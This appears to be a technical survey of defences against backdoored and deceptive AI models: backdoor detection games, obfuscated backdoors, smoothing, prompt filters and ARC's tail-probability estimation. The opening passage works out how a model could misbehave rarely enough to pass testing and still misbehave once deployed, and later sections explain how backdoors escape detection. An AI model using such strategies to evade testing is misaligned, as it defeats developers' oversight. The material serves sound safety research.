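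If a model can't distinguish testing from deployment, it could still misbehave at random, rarely enough to have a good chance of passing the tests. Suppose it behaves well with probability $p$ on each input. The chance that it passes $N$ tests and then misbehaves at least once in $M$ later uses is $p^N(1 - p^M)$, which is greatest when $p^M = N/(N+M)$. With a million tests and nine million later uses, the rate that maximizes this chance is about one bad output in 3.9 million. The model then has a 77% chance of passing the tests and, if it is deployed, a 90% chance of misbehaving at least once.

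### What defenders know about training

Christiano and colleagues themselves point out a flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment. In their formal game, the attacker must be able to install a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender's success depends on this requirement. A deceptive model's triggers depend on its architecture and training data, so the requirement doesn't apply. A defence that trains another model on similar data may also fail, because similar training produced the deception.

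In other respects, the analogy makes the defenders' position look worse than it is. Christiano and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation to build a backdoor that no efficient defender can catch even when looking at the trigger, and they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a backdoor. A trained network may still be obfuscated in the looser sense of being very hard for people to understand. But its developer has the whole training record, including the data, whereas a cryptographic attacker would keep the equivalent information secret. In Christiano and colleagues' construction, anyone with the original secret key could recompute the clean model's answer to any input and see whether the backdoored model's answer differed.

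For a poisoned model, the training record is even more useful because it contains the triggers themselves. The developer must still find them in a very large amount of harmless text, but any they find are the labelled examples that Kaneko's theorem requires. The training record of a model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 doesn't contain those factors. At most, it could help the developer discover that the factors are the trigger, which would be reason enough not to deploy the model.

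## Is a trigger easier to catch at run time than to find in advance?

A defender who can't find a trigger in advance may still recognise one when it arrives. With the signature backdoor, only someone with the signing key can produce a trigger, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone with the public verification key can recognise one. A bank that found this verification key in its loan model could check every application for a valid signature and reject any that had one.

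A catastrophe detector can also expose a trigger if the model's output is plainly catastrophic, but many backdoors produce outputs that look ordinary. "Approve the loan" is a normal answer, and the bank can tell that it is wrong only if it knows what an honest model would have answered. The defender then has to recognise the trigger some other way, or get the honest answer without recognising the trigger.

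### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues study this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. They fix a class of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game has five moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $D$ over inputs and an honest function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
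3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender gets the function's full description and can also see its answers on more random inputs from $D$.
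5. The defender accepts or rejects, and wins by accepting $f$ or rejecting $f^*$.

Guessing wins half the time, but a good method must win nearly always, even against the attacker's best choice of functions and distribution. The result is therefore worst-case over functions but average-case over triggers.

It matters that the attacker chooses $f$ before seeing $x^*$. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one $n$-bit input, and $D$ is uniform. If the attacker saw $x^*$ first, they would remove a backdoor instead of adding one, by picking the $f$ that outputs 1 on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other random input. Either way, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated input, and could do no better than guess.

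In the actual game, the attacker must choose $f$ first. The trigger is then almost certainly an input where $f$ outputs 0, so $f^*$ must output 1 on it, and the defender can win by rejecting any input where $f^*$ outputs 1.

### How rare the change must be

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class produce every possible pattern of answers. The class in the last example has VC dimension 1, because no function in it outputs 1 on two different inputs.

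For a class of VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ and at most $1 - (d-1)\varepsilon/2$, except that it never falls below one half. If $d = 1{,}000$ and the backdoor changes one input in a million, that chance is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If the backdoor changes one input in a thousand, it is at most 50.05%. So the defence works when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

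When $\varepsilon$ is larger than that, the attacker can take $d$ inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, choose $f$ to give a random pattern on them, and then flip the answer on $x^*$. The result is also a random pattern, so nothing distinguishes the flipped answer from the others.

When changes are rarer, the defender can use the suspect function to predict what the unaltered function would output on a given input. The defender draws a sample small enough that it probably contains no changed inputs, labels it with the suspect function, and uses the labeled sample to predict the output on the given input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's actual output.

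In the one-in-a-million example, each sample contains 200,000 inputs and has at most a 20% chance of including a changed one. The prediction method, published by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth in 1994, is wrong on at most 0.5% of random inputs when the sample contains no changed inputs. It doesn't require labelled examples of triggers, which the defenders in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* needed.

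### Efficient defenders and punctured keys

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, but for some classes of functions an efficient learning algorithm can replace it. A class is efficiently learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class, under any distribution, and very probably produce an accurate predictor. Christiano and colleagues proved that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, provided the backdoor changes the function's output on a small enough share of inputs.

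The converse probably fails, meaning that some classes of functions can be defended but not learned. One example is a class of functions that look completely random, each with one stored exception. Nobody can learn such a function from examples, but a defender who has its description can check whether the input is the exception. The proof assumes that all programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that the same gap between defending and learning exists for ordinary programs if one-way functions exist.

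If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers essentially any computation that runs in polynomial time. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key $K$ to assign each input a fixed bit that looks random to anyone without the key. The attacker can "puncture" the key at an input $x^*$. The punctured key gives the right bit on every other input, but no efficient observer can use it to learn anything about the bit on $x^*$.

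The honest function is an obfuscated copy of the program with key $K$. The backdoored function is an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and the wrong bit for $x^*$. We can get from one to the other in two steps:

1. Replace $K$ with the punctured key and store the correct bit for $x^*$. The program still computes the same function, so obfuscation hides the change.
2. Replace the stored bit with its opposite. To notice this, the defender would have to know which bit is correct, and the punctured key doesn't reveal it.

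The defender has the trigger and the function's full description but still can't do noticeably better than guessing. Only one of the $2^n$ inputs has changed, so a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game. The difficulty is therefore purely computational.

This result doesn't affect a defender with a reliable catastrophe detector. The honest function outputs 0 on about half of all inputs and 1 on the rest, so neither output can be catastrophic in itself. If the backdoor produced a plainly catastrophic output, the detector would catch it however well the attacker had obfuscated the program.

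### Deep leaves in decision trees

For decision trees, a defender can catch the trigger with very little computation. A decision tree examines one input bit at a time, choosing a branch after each, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. A leaf reached after examining $k$ different bits receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of uniformly random inputs, so the defender counts the bits examined and rejects the input if there are too many.

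Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to be wrong at most 1% of the time. The defender rejects any input whose leaf receives at most one input in 100,000. The path to such a leaf is at least 17 bits long. With an honest tree, the defender rejects at most 1% of random inputs, because there are at most 1,000 such leaves and each receives at most 0.001% of inputs.

In a backdoored tree, the trigger almost always follows a long path. A tree gives the same answer to every input that reaches a given leaf, so $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on all inputs that share the trigger's leaf in both trees. If the trigger's paths in $f$ and $f^*$ examine $j$ and $k$ bits, these inputs make up at least a fraction $2^{-(j+k)}$ of all inputs. The trees can disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$, so $2^{-(j+k)}$ can't exceed $\varepsilon$. The trigger is random, so its path in $f$ is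 probably short, and its path in $f^*$ must therefore be long. In this example, the guarantee holds only if the backdoor changes the answer on fewer than one input in ten billion.

This defence runs the tree once and is faster than any learning algorithm could be. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They would like similar defences for other classes of function but have few examples.

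An obvious run-time test for logical formulas would look for gates that receive unusual combinations of signals. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats this test. The backdoor changes the answer on only one input, but every gate receives every combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that switches on for only one input in $2^{n-1}$, so a defender might have to simplify a formula before inspecting it.

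### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

A defender can sometimes avoid the effect of a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, developed methods for this from earlier work on programs that correct their own errors.

The simplest case is a task whose right answers are linear, meaning that $f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)$. An example is whether a certain group of input bits contains an odd number of ones, with all additions done modulo 2. Suppose a model $h$ gives the right answer on 99% of inputs and a saboteur has chosen the other 1%. To find the right answer for $x$, the defender picks a random $r$ and computes

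$$h(x + r) - h(r).$$

Whatever $x$ is, $r$ and $x + r$ are each uniformly random, so the model errs on each with probability at most 1%. The difference between its two answers is therefore right at least 98% of the time. If the defender repeats this for 15 random values of $r$ and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is below one in a billion.

The method works on triggers because the defender never relies on the model's answer to $x$ itself. It corrects accidental errors just as well as planted ones, and it needs only black-box access to the model.

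This doesn't work directly when inputs are real numbers in a bounded region, because $x + r$ may fall outside the region or somewhere the model is unreliable. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan instead pick two random points on a line through $x$, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. They extend a straight line through the model's two answers to predict the answer at $x$, repeat this with other pairs, and take the median of the predictions.

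The drawback is that small errors grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, $n$. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, for example, half the volume lies in an outer shell whose thickness is 0.07% of the radius. If $x$ is at the centre, both points are usually close to the surface and to each other, so extending the line back to the centre multiplies small errors by about 1,000. A refined version reduces this growth to about $n^{0.9}$ if the noise in the true labels is harmless, and prevents the saboteur from pushing the average answer up or down. In the basic version, the number of model runs doesn't depend on $n$, whereas learning a linear function from scratch requires a number of examples proportional to $n$.

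The same approach works for polynomials. For degree $k$, the defender needs $k + 1$ points on the line, and errors can grow by a factor of about $(nk^2)^k$. With 1,000 inputs and degree 2, this factor is about 16 million.

Another method works for "Fourier-heavy" functions of bits. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which indicates whether some group of bits contains an odd number of ones. In a Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree or a function that depends on only a few bits, every parity that appears has a substantial weight. The defender queries the suspect model to find the important parities, then measures their weights on trusted data. A sufficiently accurate model must contain the same important parities whether or not it has a backdoor, so the saboteur can't influence the result.

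These methods make different assumptions from the game above. The saboteur can choose the trigger but not the task, and the defender must know roughly what kind of function gives the right answers. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that, for arbitrary distributions, black-box queries to an existing model give no real advantage over learning from random examples, so the defender might as well train a new model.

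### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing requires much less knowledge of the task. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each and averages the results. For a model $h$ with scores between $-1$ and 1, let $\tilde{h}$ be the average score under normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that

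$$|\tilde{h}(x) - \tilde{h}(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|,$$

for any model $h$, however malicious. A trigger that moves the input by much less than $\sigma$ therefore can't change the smoothed score much. In return, the defender loses some accuracy. If the true score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the $d$-dimensional inputs are uniformly distributed over some region, the average error rises by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$.

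The guarantee is weak for large inputs. The signature hidden in the photograph from an earlier section changes up to 513 colour values by one brightness level each. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, this moves the image by a distance of up to about 0.09. To guarantee that the score shifts by no more than a quarter, the formula requires $\sigma$ to be about 1.4, more than the difference between black and white. A tighter calculation lowers this to about 0.3, but noise at that level would still obscure much of the picture.

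Much less noise would stop this trigger. A signature with one wrong bit is invalid, and noise of two brightness levels would corrupt the signature in practically every copy. But a saboteur who expected this could use an error-correcting code to let the model recover the signature from a damaged copy. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such a backdoor survives noise that is small compared with the change the saboteur makes. The defender must therefore know how large a change could go unnoticed, and a saboteur who knows $\sigma$ can make a larger change.

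Smoothing makes the answers to nearby inputs similar, but not necessarily right. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan point out that a saboteur with a particular target $x$ can make the model wrong on everything near $x$. This barely affects overall accuracy, but the model then gives the same wrong answer on nearly all the noisy copies of $x$. Their own methods avoid this problem by running the model on points spread across the whole distribution.

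For some networks, even knowing the size of the trigger doesn't help. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built the cosine-network backdoor but did not test smoothing against it. In the earlier example of that backdoor, the key has length 20 and the inputs have 10,000 coordinates. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate would typically shift each cosine by about a full turn, so the network's answers would become random long before the noise was strong enough to protect against the key.

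Researchers have also used smoothing against poisoned training data. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adds noise to the training data as well as the test input, and guarantees the prediction only if the attacker has changed fewer than a certain number of values. *RAB* (2020) smooths over whole classifiers and has a similar limit.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

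Developers can also screen prompts before they reach the model, using a separate filter that usually needs much less compute than the model does. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, any filter that runs much faster than the model fails to distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that there are puzzles that take little work to create but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, as a backdoored model might, any polynomial-time filter can fail, even one that runs for as long as the model or longer. This second result assumes only that one-way functions exist.

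Ball and colleagues also describe cases where harm is hard to judge and no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs, such as a complex business plan with damaging consequences that nobody would notice on reading it. They agree that filtering outputs is easy if an efficient catastrophe detector exists.

Both results show that bad cases exist, but not how often real filters fail on real prompts. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models are contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. The main theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, or one that can read the model's internal activity. Developers who use an equally powerful filter must make sure that the filter itself is safe.

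Other theoretical work favours run-time defences. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) compared defenders who publish a fixed model with defenders who can compute further after seeing the attacker's input. They constructed a task in which each question gives a point in a long step-by-step calculation, and every correct answer continues from there. An attacker can feed a fixed model its own answers until the calculation reaches a point the model's training didn't prepare it for. Encryption hides how far the calculation has gone, so the model can't detect that these questions are unusual.

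A defender who computes at run time can continue the calculation from wherever the question starts. If training takes $10^{12}$ steps, about $10^6$ more steps at run time are enough, ignoring smaller factors. No fixed model with limited running time can resist the attack on a comparable training budget.

The proof relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions and an artificial task, and the run-time calculation doesn't use the trained model. Gluch and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning models generally became harder to attack when they had more time to think, with exceptions such as when the attacker could make the model think less.

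### Networks of realistic size

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* notes that a neural network's VC dimension is polynomial in its number of parameters. Suppose the VC dimension of a large model is $10^{11}$. The backdoor would have to change the model's output on fewer than one input in $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ for the voting defence to guarantee a 99% chance of winning. A trigger that depends on a random 128-bit value easily meets this condition. But the defender would have to run the model on about $3 \times 10^{13}$ inputs for each vote, and the prediction method would then take exponential time.

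The impossibility result for circuits carries over to neural networks, because they can imitate any circuit with a modest increase in size. If obfuscation is possible, no efficient method can defend every network in this game. This result concerns the worst case, where an attacker has obfuscated the network. It is an open question whether an efficient method could protect most networks that ordinary training produces. Christiano and colleagues don't know the answer even for circuits of logarithmic depth, a much simpler class.

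Self-correction and smoothing avoid this problem with size because the number of model runs they need doesn't depend on the number of parameters. But self-correction requires a known relationship between the right answer to one input and the right answers to random others, as in the linear case. Nobody has found one for general questions to a language model, and Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan leave open whether common real-world tasks have suitable structure. Smoothing is practical for image classifiers, but it only protects against small changes to an input, so it offers no guarantee against a trigger such as a news report, which changes what the input means.

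A run-time check can take very little compute when the developer knows the trigger condition, as with the model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048. A developer who doesn't know the condition would need a catastrophe detector to check each output before it took effect.

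## Can the chance of catastrophe be estimated without finding an input?

If running a catastrophe detector on every output is impractical, a developer could try to estimate in advance how often it would flag one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to deduce this tail probability, $P(C(M(x)) = 1)$ for inputs $x$ drawn from a distribution $D$, from the network's weights, without first finding a catastrophic input. This probability is an average over inputs to one model. Most of ARC's results so far also average over networks with random weights rather than trained ones.

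### Three one-in-a-million conditions

Suppose the detector goes off only when an output meets three conditions, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability $(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. A tester who ran the model on a million random inputs a second would wait about 32,000 years on average for the first hit.

*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives this example. A tester who knows the detector has this structure can measure each condition separately. About three million runs in all would give only about one hit per condition. Measuring each probability to within about 10% would take a hundred times as many runs, which is still feasible.

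The estimate relies on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A few million samples would expose that case, but they would almost certainly miss a weaker correlation that raised the joint probability from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-10}$. The tester therefore has to establish independence by examining how $M$ and $C$ compute their answers.

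The Center imagines an explanation of the network written in a formal language, and an algorithm that computes an estimate from it. It doesn't expect people to do this by hand. The explanation might be as long as the network and just as unreadable, whereas most research on the inner workings of neural networks aims for a partial account that people can follow.

### Passing a bell curve through the network

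The simplest method treats $M$ followed by $C$ as one large network and describes the activity in each layer by a multivariate normal distribution, or Gaussian. This has a mean for each neuron and a covariance for each pair, which measures how much the two vary together. The method starts with a Gaussian for the inputs. For each layer in turn, it computes the mean and covariance of the layer's outputs and replaces their true distribution with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. Finally, it estimates the probability that the detector outputs 1.

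A single ReLU illustrates the error from replacing the true distribution of outputs with a normal one. If the neuron's input is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its output has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58. The true output exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, but a normal curve with that mean and standard deviation gives about 0.000004, roughly 320 times too low. The curve also assigns a probability of about 25% to negative outputs, which a ReLU can't produce. In a wide network, much of this error disappears at the next layer, because each neuron there adds up hundreds of outputs, and a sum of many nearly independent numbers is close to normal.

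A developer could use this method for a kind of adversarial training that doesn't depend on individual examples. The developer would adjust the mean and covariance of the starting Gaussian to maximize the estimated probability of catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate.

However, the method discards information about how each layer computed its values. The Center illustrates this with an example by Thomas Read. Let $h$ be a function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs, in a pattern that looks random. The first layer passes on $x$ and $h(x)$. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again from $x$ and outputs 1 if the two values of $h(x)$ agree. They always do, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 100%. But the Gaussian method can't represent the complicated relationship between $x$ and $h(x)$, so it treats the two values of $h(x)$ as independent coin flips and estimates the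 probability as 50%.

The error can be far larger than a factor of two. If a model behaved catastrophically whenever 20 such comparisons all succeeded, it would do so on every input, but the same reasoning would put the probability at $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. An estimator could avoid the mistake if it detected that both layers compute the same function and treated $h(x)$ as a single coin flip, but it would have to describe all the layers together instead of one at a time.

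If a joint description gives any probability to combinations of activity that no input can produce, the estimate will be wrong for a model that checks its own activity for consistency. The checks always pass, but the estimate will include some chance that they fail. If the description allows only combinations that some input produces, the estimate is the exact catastrophe rate on some distribution of real inputs, so it can be above zero only if a catastrophic input exists.

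Suppose a model has $N$ possible inputs and is equally likely to have one catastrophic input or none, and no efficient algorithm can tell which. The sensible estimate of the chance of catastrophe is $1/(2N)$, but an estimator of this kind can't give that answer without in effect determining whether the catastrophic input exists. The Center suggests tracking summary statistics, such as means and correlations, even if no actual distribution has all of them.

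### The complexity objection

Deciding whether a network has a catastrophic input is NP-hard, so computing the exact tail probability is at least as hard. Computing an estimate guaranteed to be within a fixed factor, such as two, is also NP-hard, because the estimate would have to be zero exactly when the true probability is zero. Random sampling avoids this difficulty because its error is additive. With 10,000 runs, it typically comes within 0.01 of the true probability for any model, but that error is far too large to distinguish a probability of $10^{-18}$ from one of $10^{-10}$.

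The Center accepts that accurate estimates are infeasible in general and aims for estimates that are as good as the available information allows. The three-clause formula in its 3-SAT example shows what information an estimator might use. Here $\vee$ means "or", $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not":

$$(x_1 \vee \neg x_3 \vee x_4) \wedge (\neg x_2 \vee x_3 \vee \neg x_5) \wedge (x_2 \vee \neg x_4 \vee x_5)$$

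The independence estimate of $(7/8)^3$, or about 0.67, is higher than the true 20/32 because no two clauses can fail on the same setting. Each clause fails on 4 of the 32 settings. The first fails only when $x_3$ is true and the second only when $x_3$ is false, so they never fail together. In the same way, $x_2$ keeps the second and third from failing together, and $x_4$ does so for the first and third. The failures therefore cover 12 different settings, whereas independent failures would overlap and cover only about 10.6. An estimator could correct for this by using the formula to account for the shared variables, without trying any setting.

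Structure can matter much more than this. Suppose one variable appears in 20 clauses of a longer formula, always without "not", and those clauses share no other variables. When the variable is true, all 20 clauses hold. When it is false, each clause holds with probability 3/4. The chance that all 20 hold is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (3/4)^{20}\right) \approx 0.50,$$

whereas independence gives $(7/8)^{20}$, or about 0.07.

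The independence estimate is least reliable when training has selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it. The Center replies that the information that guided this selection was available during training. It hopes to run an estimator alongside training, starting with an estimate for random weights and updating it at each step with the same information. The training run shows that a process using about as much compute can have the necessary information, but it doesn't show that an estimator can turn that information into a probability.

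### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Center proposed a standard for judging such estimators, called the matching sampling principle. The Center conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of a network, an estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, now including the detector. The network takes two inputs, a context $c$ and an ordinary input $x$. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every choice of weights has an explanation $\pi$ that is at most about as long as the weights, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

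- $G$ takes no more time than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
- $G$ is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.
- On average over random contexts, the squared error is no larger than it would be for sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

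The right-hand side is the error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs. The context is included so that the same explanation has to help with many different questions and can't simply contain the answer.

The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network with $n$-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, and the estimator then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for these results should estimate $100/2^n$, because it counts the 100 outputs it has checked and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest.

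Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, turns this into a rule against ever assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, even for small parts of the network. The rule is meant for deceptive models. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its good behaviour there does not lower the estimated chance of catastrophe on other inputs.

The argument for the principle is that a large discrepancy needs a cause. Take the circuit $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_2 \wedge x_3)$. Multiplying the probabilities of its two halves gives 1/16, but the true probability is 1/8, because both halves use $x_2$. The explanation only has to include this fact. Other facts have no deeper cause. Suppose a network's output depends only on the first 10 bits of its input, and its 1,024 possible answers are effectively random. The estimator then has to run the network on all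 1,024 cases to get the exact probability. If it can run only 512, it will do only slightly better than sampling. This is why the Center hopes only to match sampling in general.

Matching the accuracy of sampling isn't enough for rare catastrophes. If the probability $p$ is well below $\varepsilon^2$, always answering "zero" gives a squared error of $p^2$, which is less than the roughly $\varepsilon^2 p$ that the inequality allows. With computation equivalent to a million runs, this applies to any probability well below one in a million. A proof of the principle would therefore not in itself produce useful tail probabilities. However, the Center expects that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

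The principle is also only a claim that an explanation exists. In a stronger version, which the Center calls "train and explain", a second algorithm is given the random choices made during training and produces the explanation in about the time that training takes. That would roughly double the computation required, which the Center considers a minor drawback. The developer could run this algorithm, but a client who receives only the finished weights could not. If a saboteur had used indistinguishability obfuscation to hide a backdoor, no efficient estimator working from the weights alone could produce noticeably different estimates for the clean and backdoored models.

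Because "mechanistic" is undefined, the principle is also hard to work on, especially for AI systems, which do better with exact problems. The Center tried to replace the word with a formal requirement that the estimator beat sampling by a small margin. The squared error of sampling is proportional to $1/N$ for $N$ samples, so the sum of these errors over $N = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ grows without limit, though very slowly. The Center conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which would require its squared error to fall only slightly faster than $1/N$.

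Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on December 4 that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample that disproves one form of the conjecture and makes the general form very likely false. They did find estimators with finite total squared error for several problems, including counting the solutions of random formulas. They describe the counterexample as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle itself, but they no longer prioritize this line of work, which had taken about a person-year.

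### The no-coincidence conjecture

A related conjecture is that certain extreme coincidences always have short explanations. The Center calls it the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns circuits that turn $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits and are reversible, meaning that two different inputs never give the same output. We call such a circuit exceptional if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

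With $n = 10$, 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each of their outputs would also end in ten zeros with probability about 1/1,024, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of having none is about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$. If somebody presents a circuit with none, its structure almost certainly explains why.

According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checker that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and meets two conditions. For every exceptional circuit, some advice of polynomial length makes the checker accept. For at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

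An exceptional circuit is like a model without catastrophic inputs, if we treat an output ending in $n$ zeros as catastrophic. But acceptance doesn't prove that a circuit is exceptional, because the checker may also accept up to 1% of random circuits, nearly all of which have such inputs. Without this allowance for mistakes, the conjecture would imply that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof of its unsatisfiability, which few theorists believe. Like the basic matching sampling principle, the conjecture doesn't provide a way to find the advice.

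### Rare outputs of small transformers

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* summarises an experiment in which Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several ways of estimating the small probability that a language model chooses a particular token as its next word. The models had one, two and four layers, and the inputs came from eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits and random English words. For each distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 tokens whose true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They had measured these probabilities by running the models on a much larger number of samples.

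Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of alternative to ordinary sampling, with a budget of about 65,000 runs for each method. In that many runs, ordinary sampling has less than a 1% chance of producing a one-in-ten-million event even once.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose the event happens only if three particular tokens appear in three positions, each with probability 1/1,000, so that its probability is $10^{-9}$. If we instead draw each token with probability 1/2, the event happens in one sample out of eight on average. We weight each of these hits by $(0.001/0.5)^3$, or $8 \times 10^{-9}$, and the average over all samples is again $10^{-9}$. One of Wu and Hilton's two versions used gradients to change the odds of each token separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs,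 favouring those that gave the target token a high score.

Activation extrapolation instead fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and uses it to calculate the chance of an event that never occurred in the sample. It requires access to the model's internals, unlike forecasts that extrapolate from black-box tests. The better version splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,000 runs provide more than four billion combinations.

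Both importance sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods. The version with separate odds was better for the smaller models, and the random walk was better for the larger ones. The simpler extrapolation method, which fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, was hardly better than giving the same estimate every time.

These results favour searching for examples over estimating without them. Importance sampling gives an estimate above zero only if it finds an input that causes the event, so it is red-teaming that also estimates probability. It works when gradients or partial successes guide the search towards the event, as they did for these tokens. It would fail on a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, because finding an input that produces a chosen 256-bit hash is infeasible. Treating the hash as random still gives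 an estimate of $2^{-256}$ for the probability.

The test was also much simpler than the problem the Center wants to solve. The input tokens were independent of each other, and the event was a single output token, which a developer could block with a filter. A catastrophic plan would involve a long series of outputs.

### Wide random networks

The Alignment Research Center's strongest positive result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights on normally distributed inputs. The method never runs the network, and it is more accurate than sampling if the network is wide enough.

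The method extends the Gaussian one by adding higher-order statistics, called cumulants, to the means and covariances it tracks. Cumulants describe, for example, how lopsided a neuron's distribution is and how three neurons vary together. With more compute, the method can track higher orders. For a layer of 256 neurons, a table of pairs has about 65,000 entries, and a table of triples has nearly 17 million.

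For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$, because each run multiplies by $n \times n$ matrices. The new method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of $n$ less. Both figures are averages over random weights and leave out constants that depend on depth. In tests on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. They often took longer to run, though, because the code wasn't optimised for the hardware.

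The advantage was greater for rare events. With about as much computation as $N$ runs, the method sometimes estimated a probability of $1/(100N)$ with an error of less than 30%. For a million runs, that probability is one in 100 million, and sampling would have only about a 1% chance of producing the event. So a developer can sometimes estimate the chance of an event without an example of it, though one in 100 million is still far larger than $10^{-18}$.

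Since the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, a developer can also train a network to lower it. The researchers did this with a small network that learned to imitate a larger one. The method worked, but no better than ordinary training.

The Center has similar results for other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that are competitive with sampling for estimating how many variable settings satisfy a random 3-SAT formula, and for two problems about random vectors and matrices. One of those two is equivalent to estimating how often a single layer of ReLUs outputs all zeros. None of the three problems involves learned weights.

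### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, a host of machine-learning competitions, ran a contest to improve on these methods. Contestants wrote programs that received the weights of a random MLP and estimated the average output of each neuron in the final layer within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Center acknowledged that the existing methods broke down as networks got deeper, but strongly predicted that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling at all.

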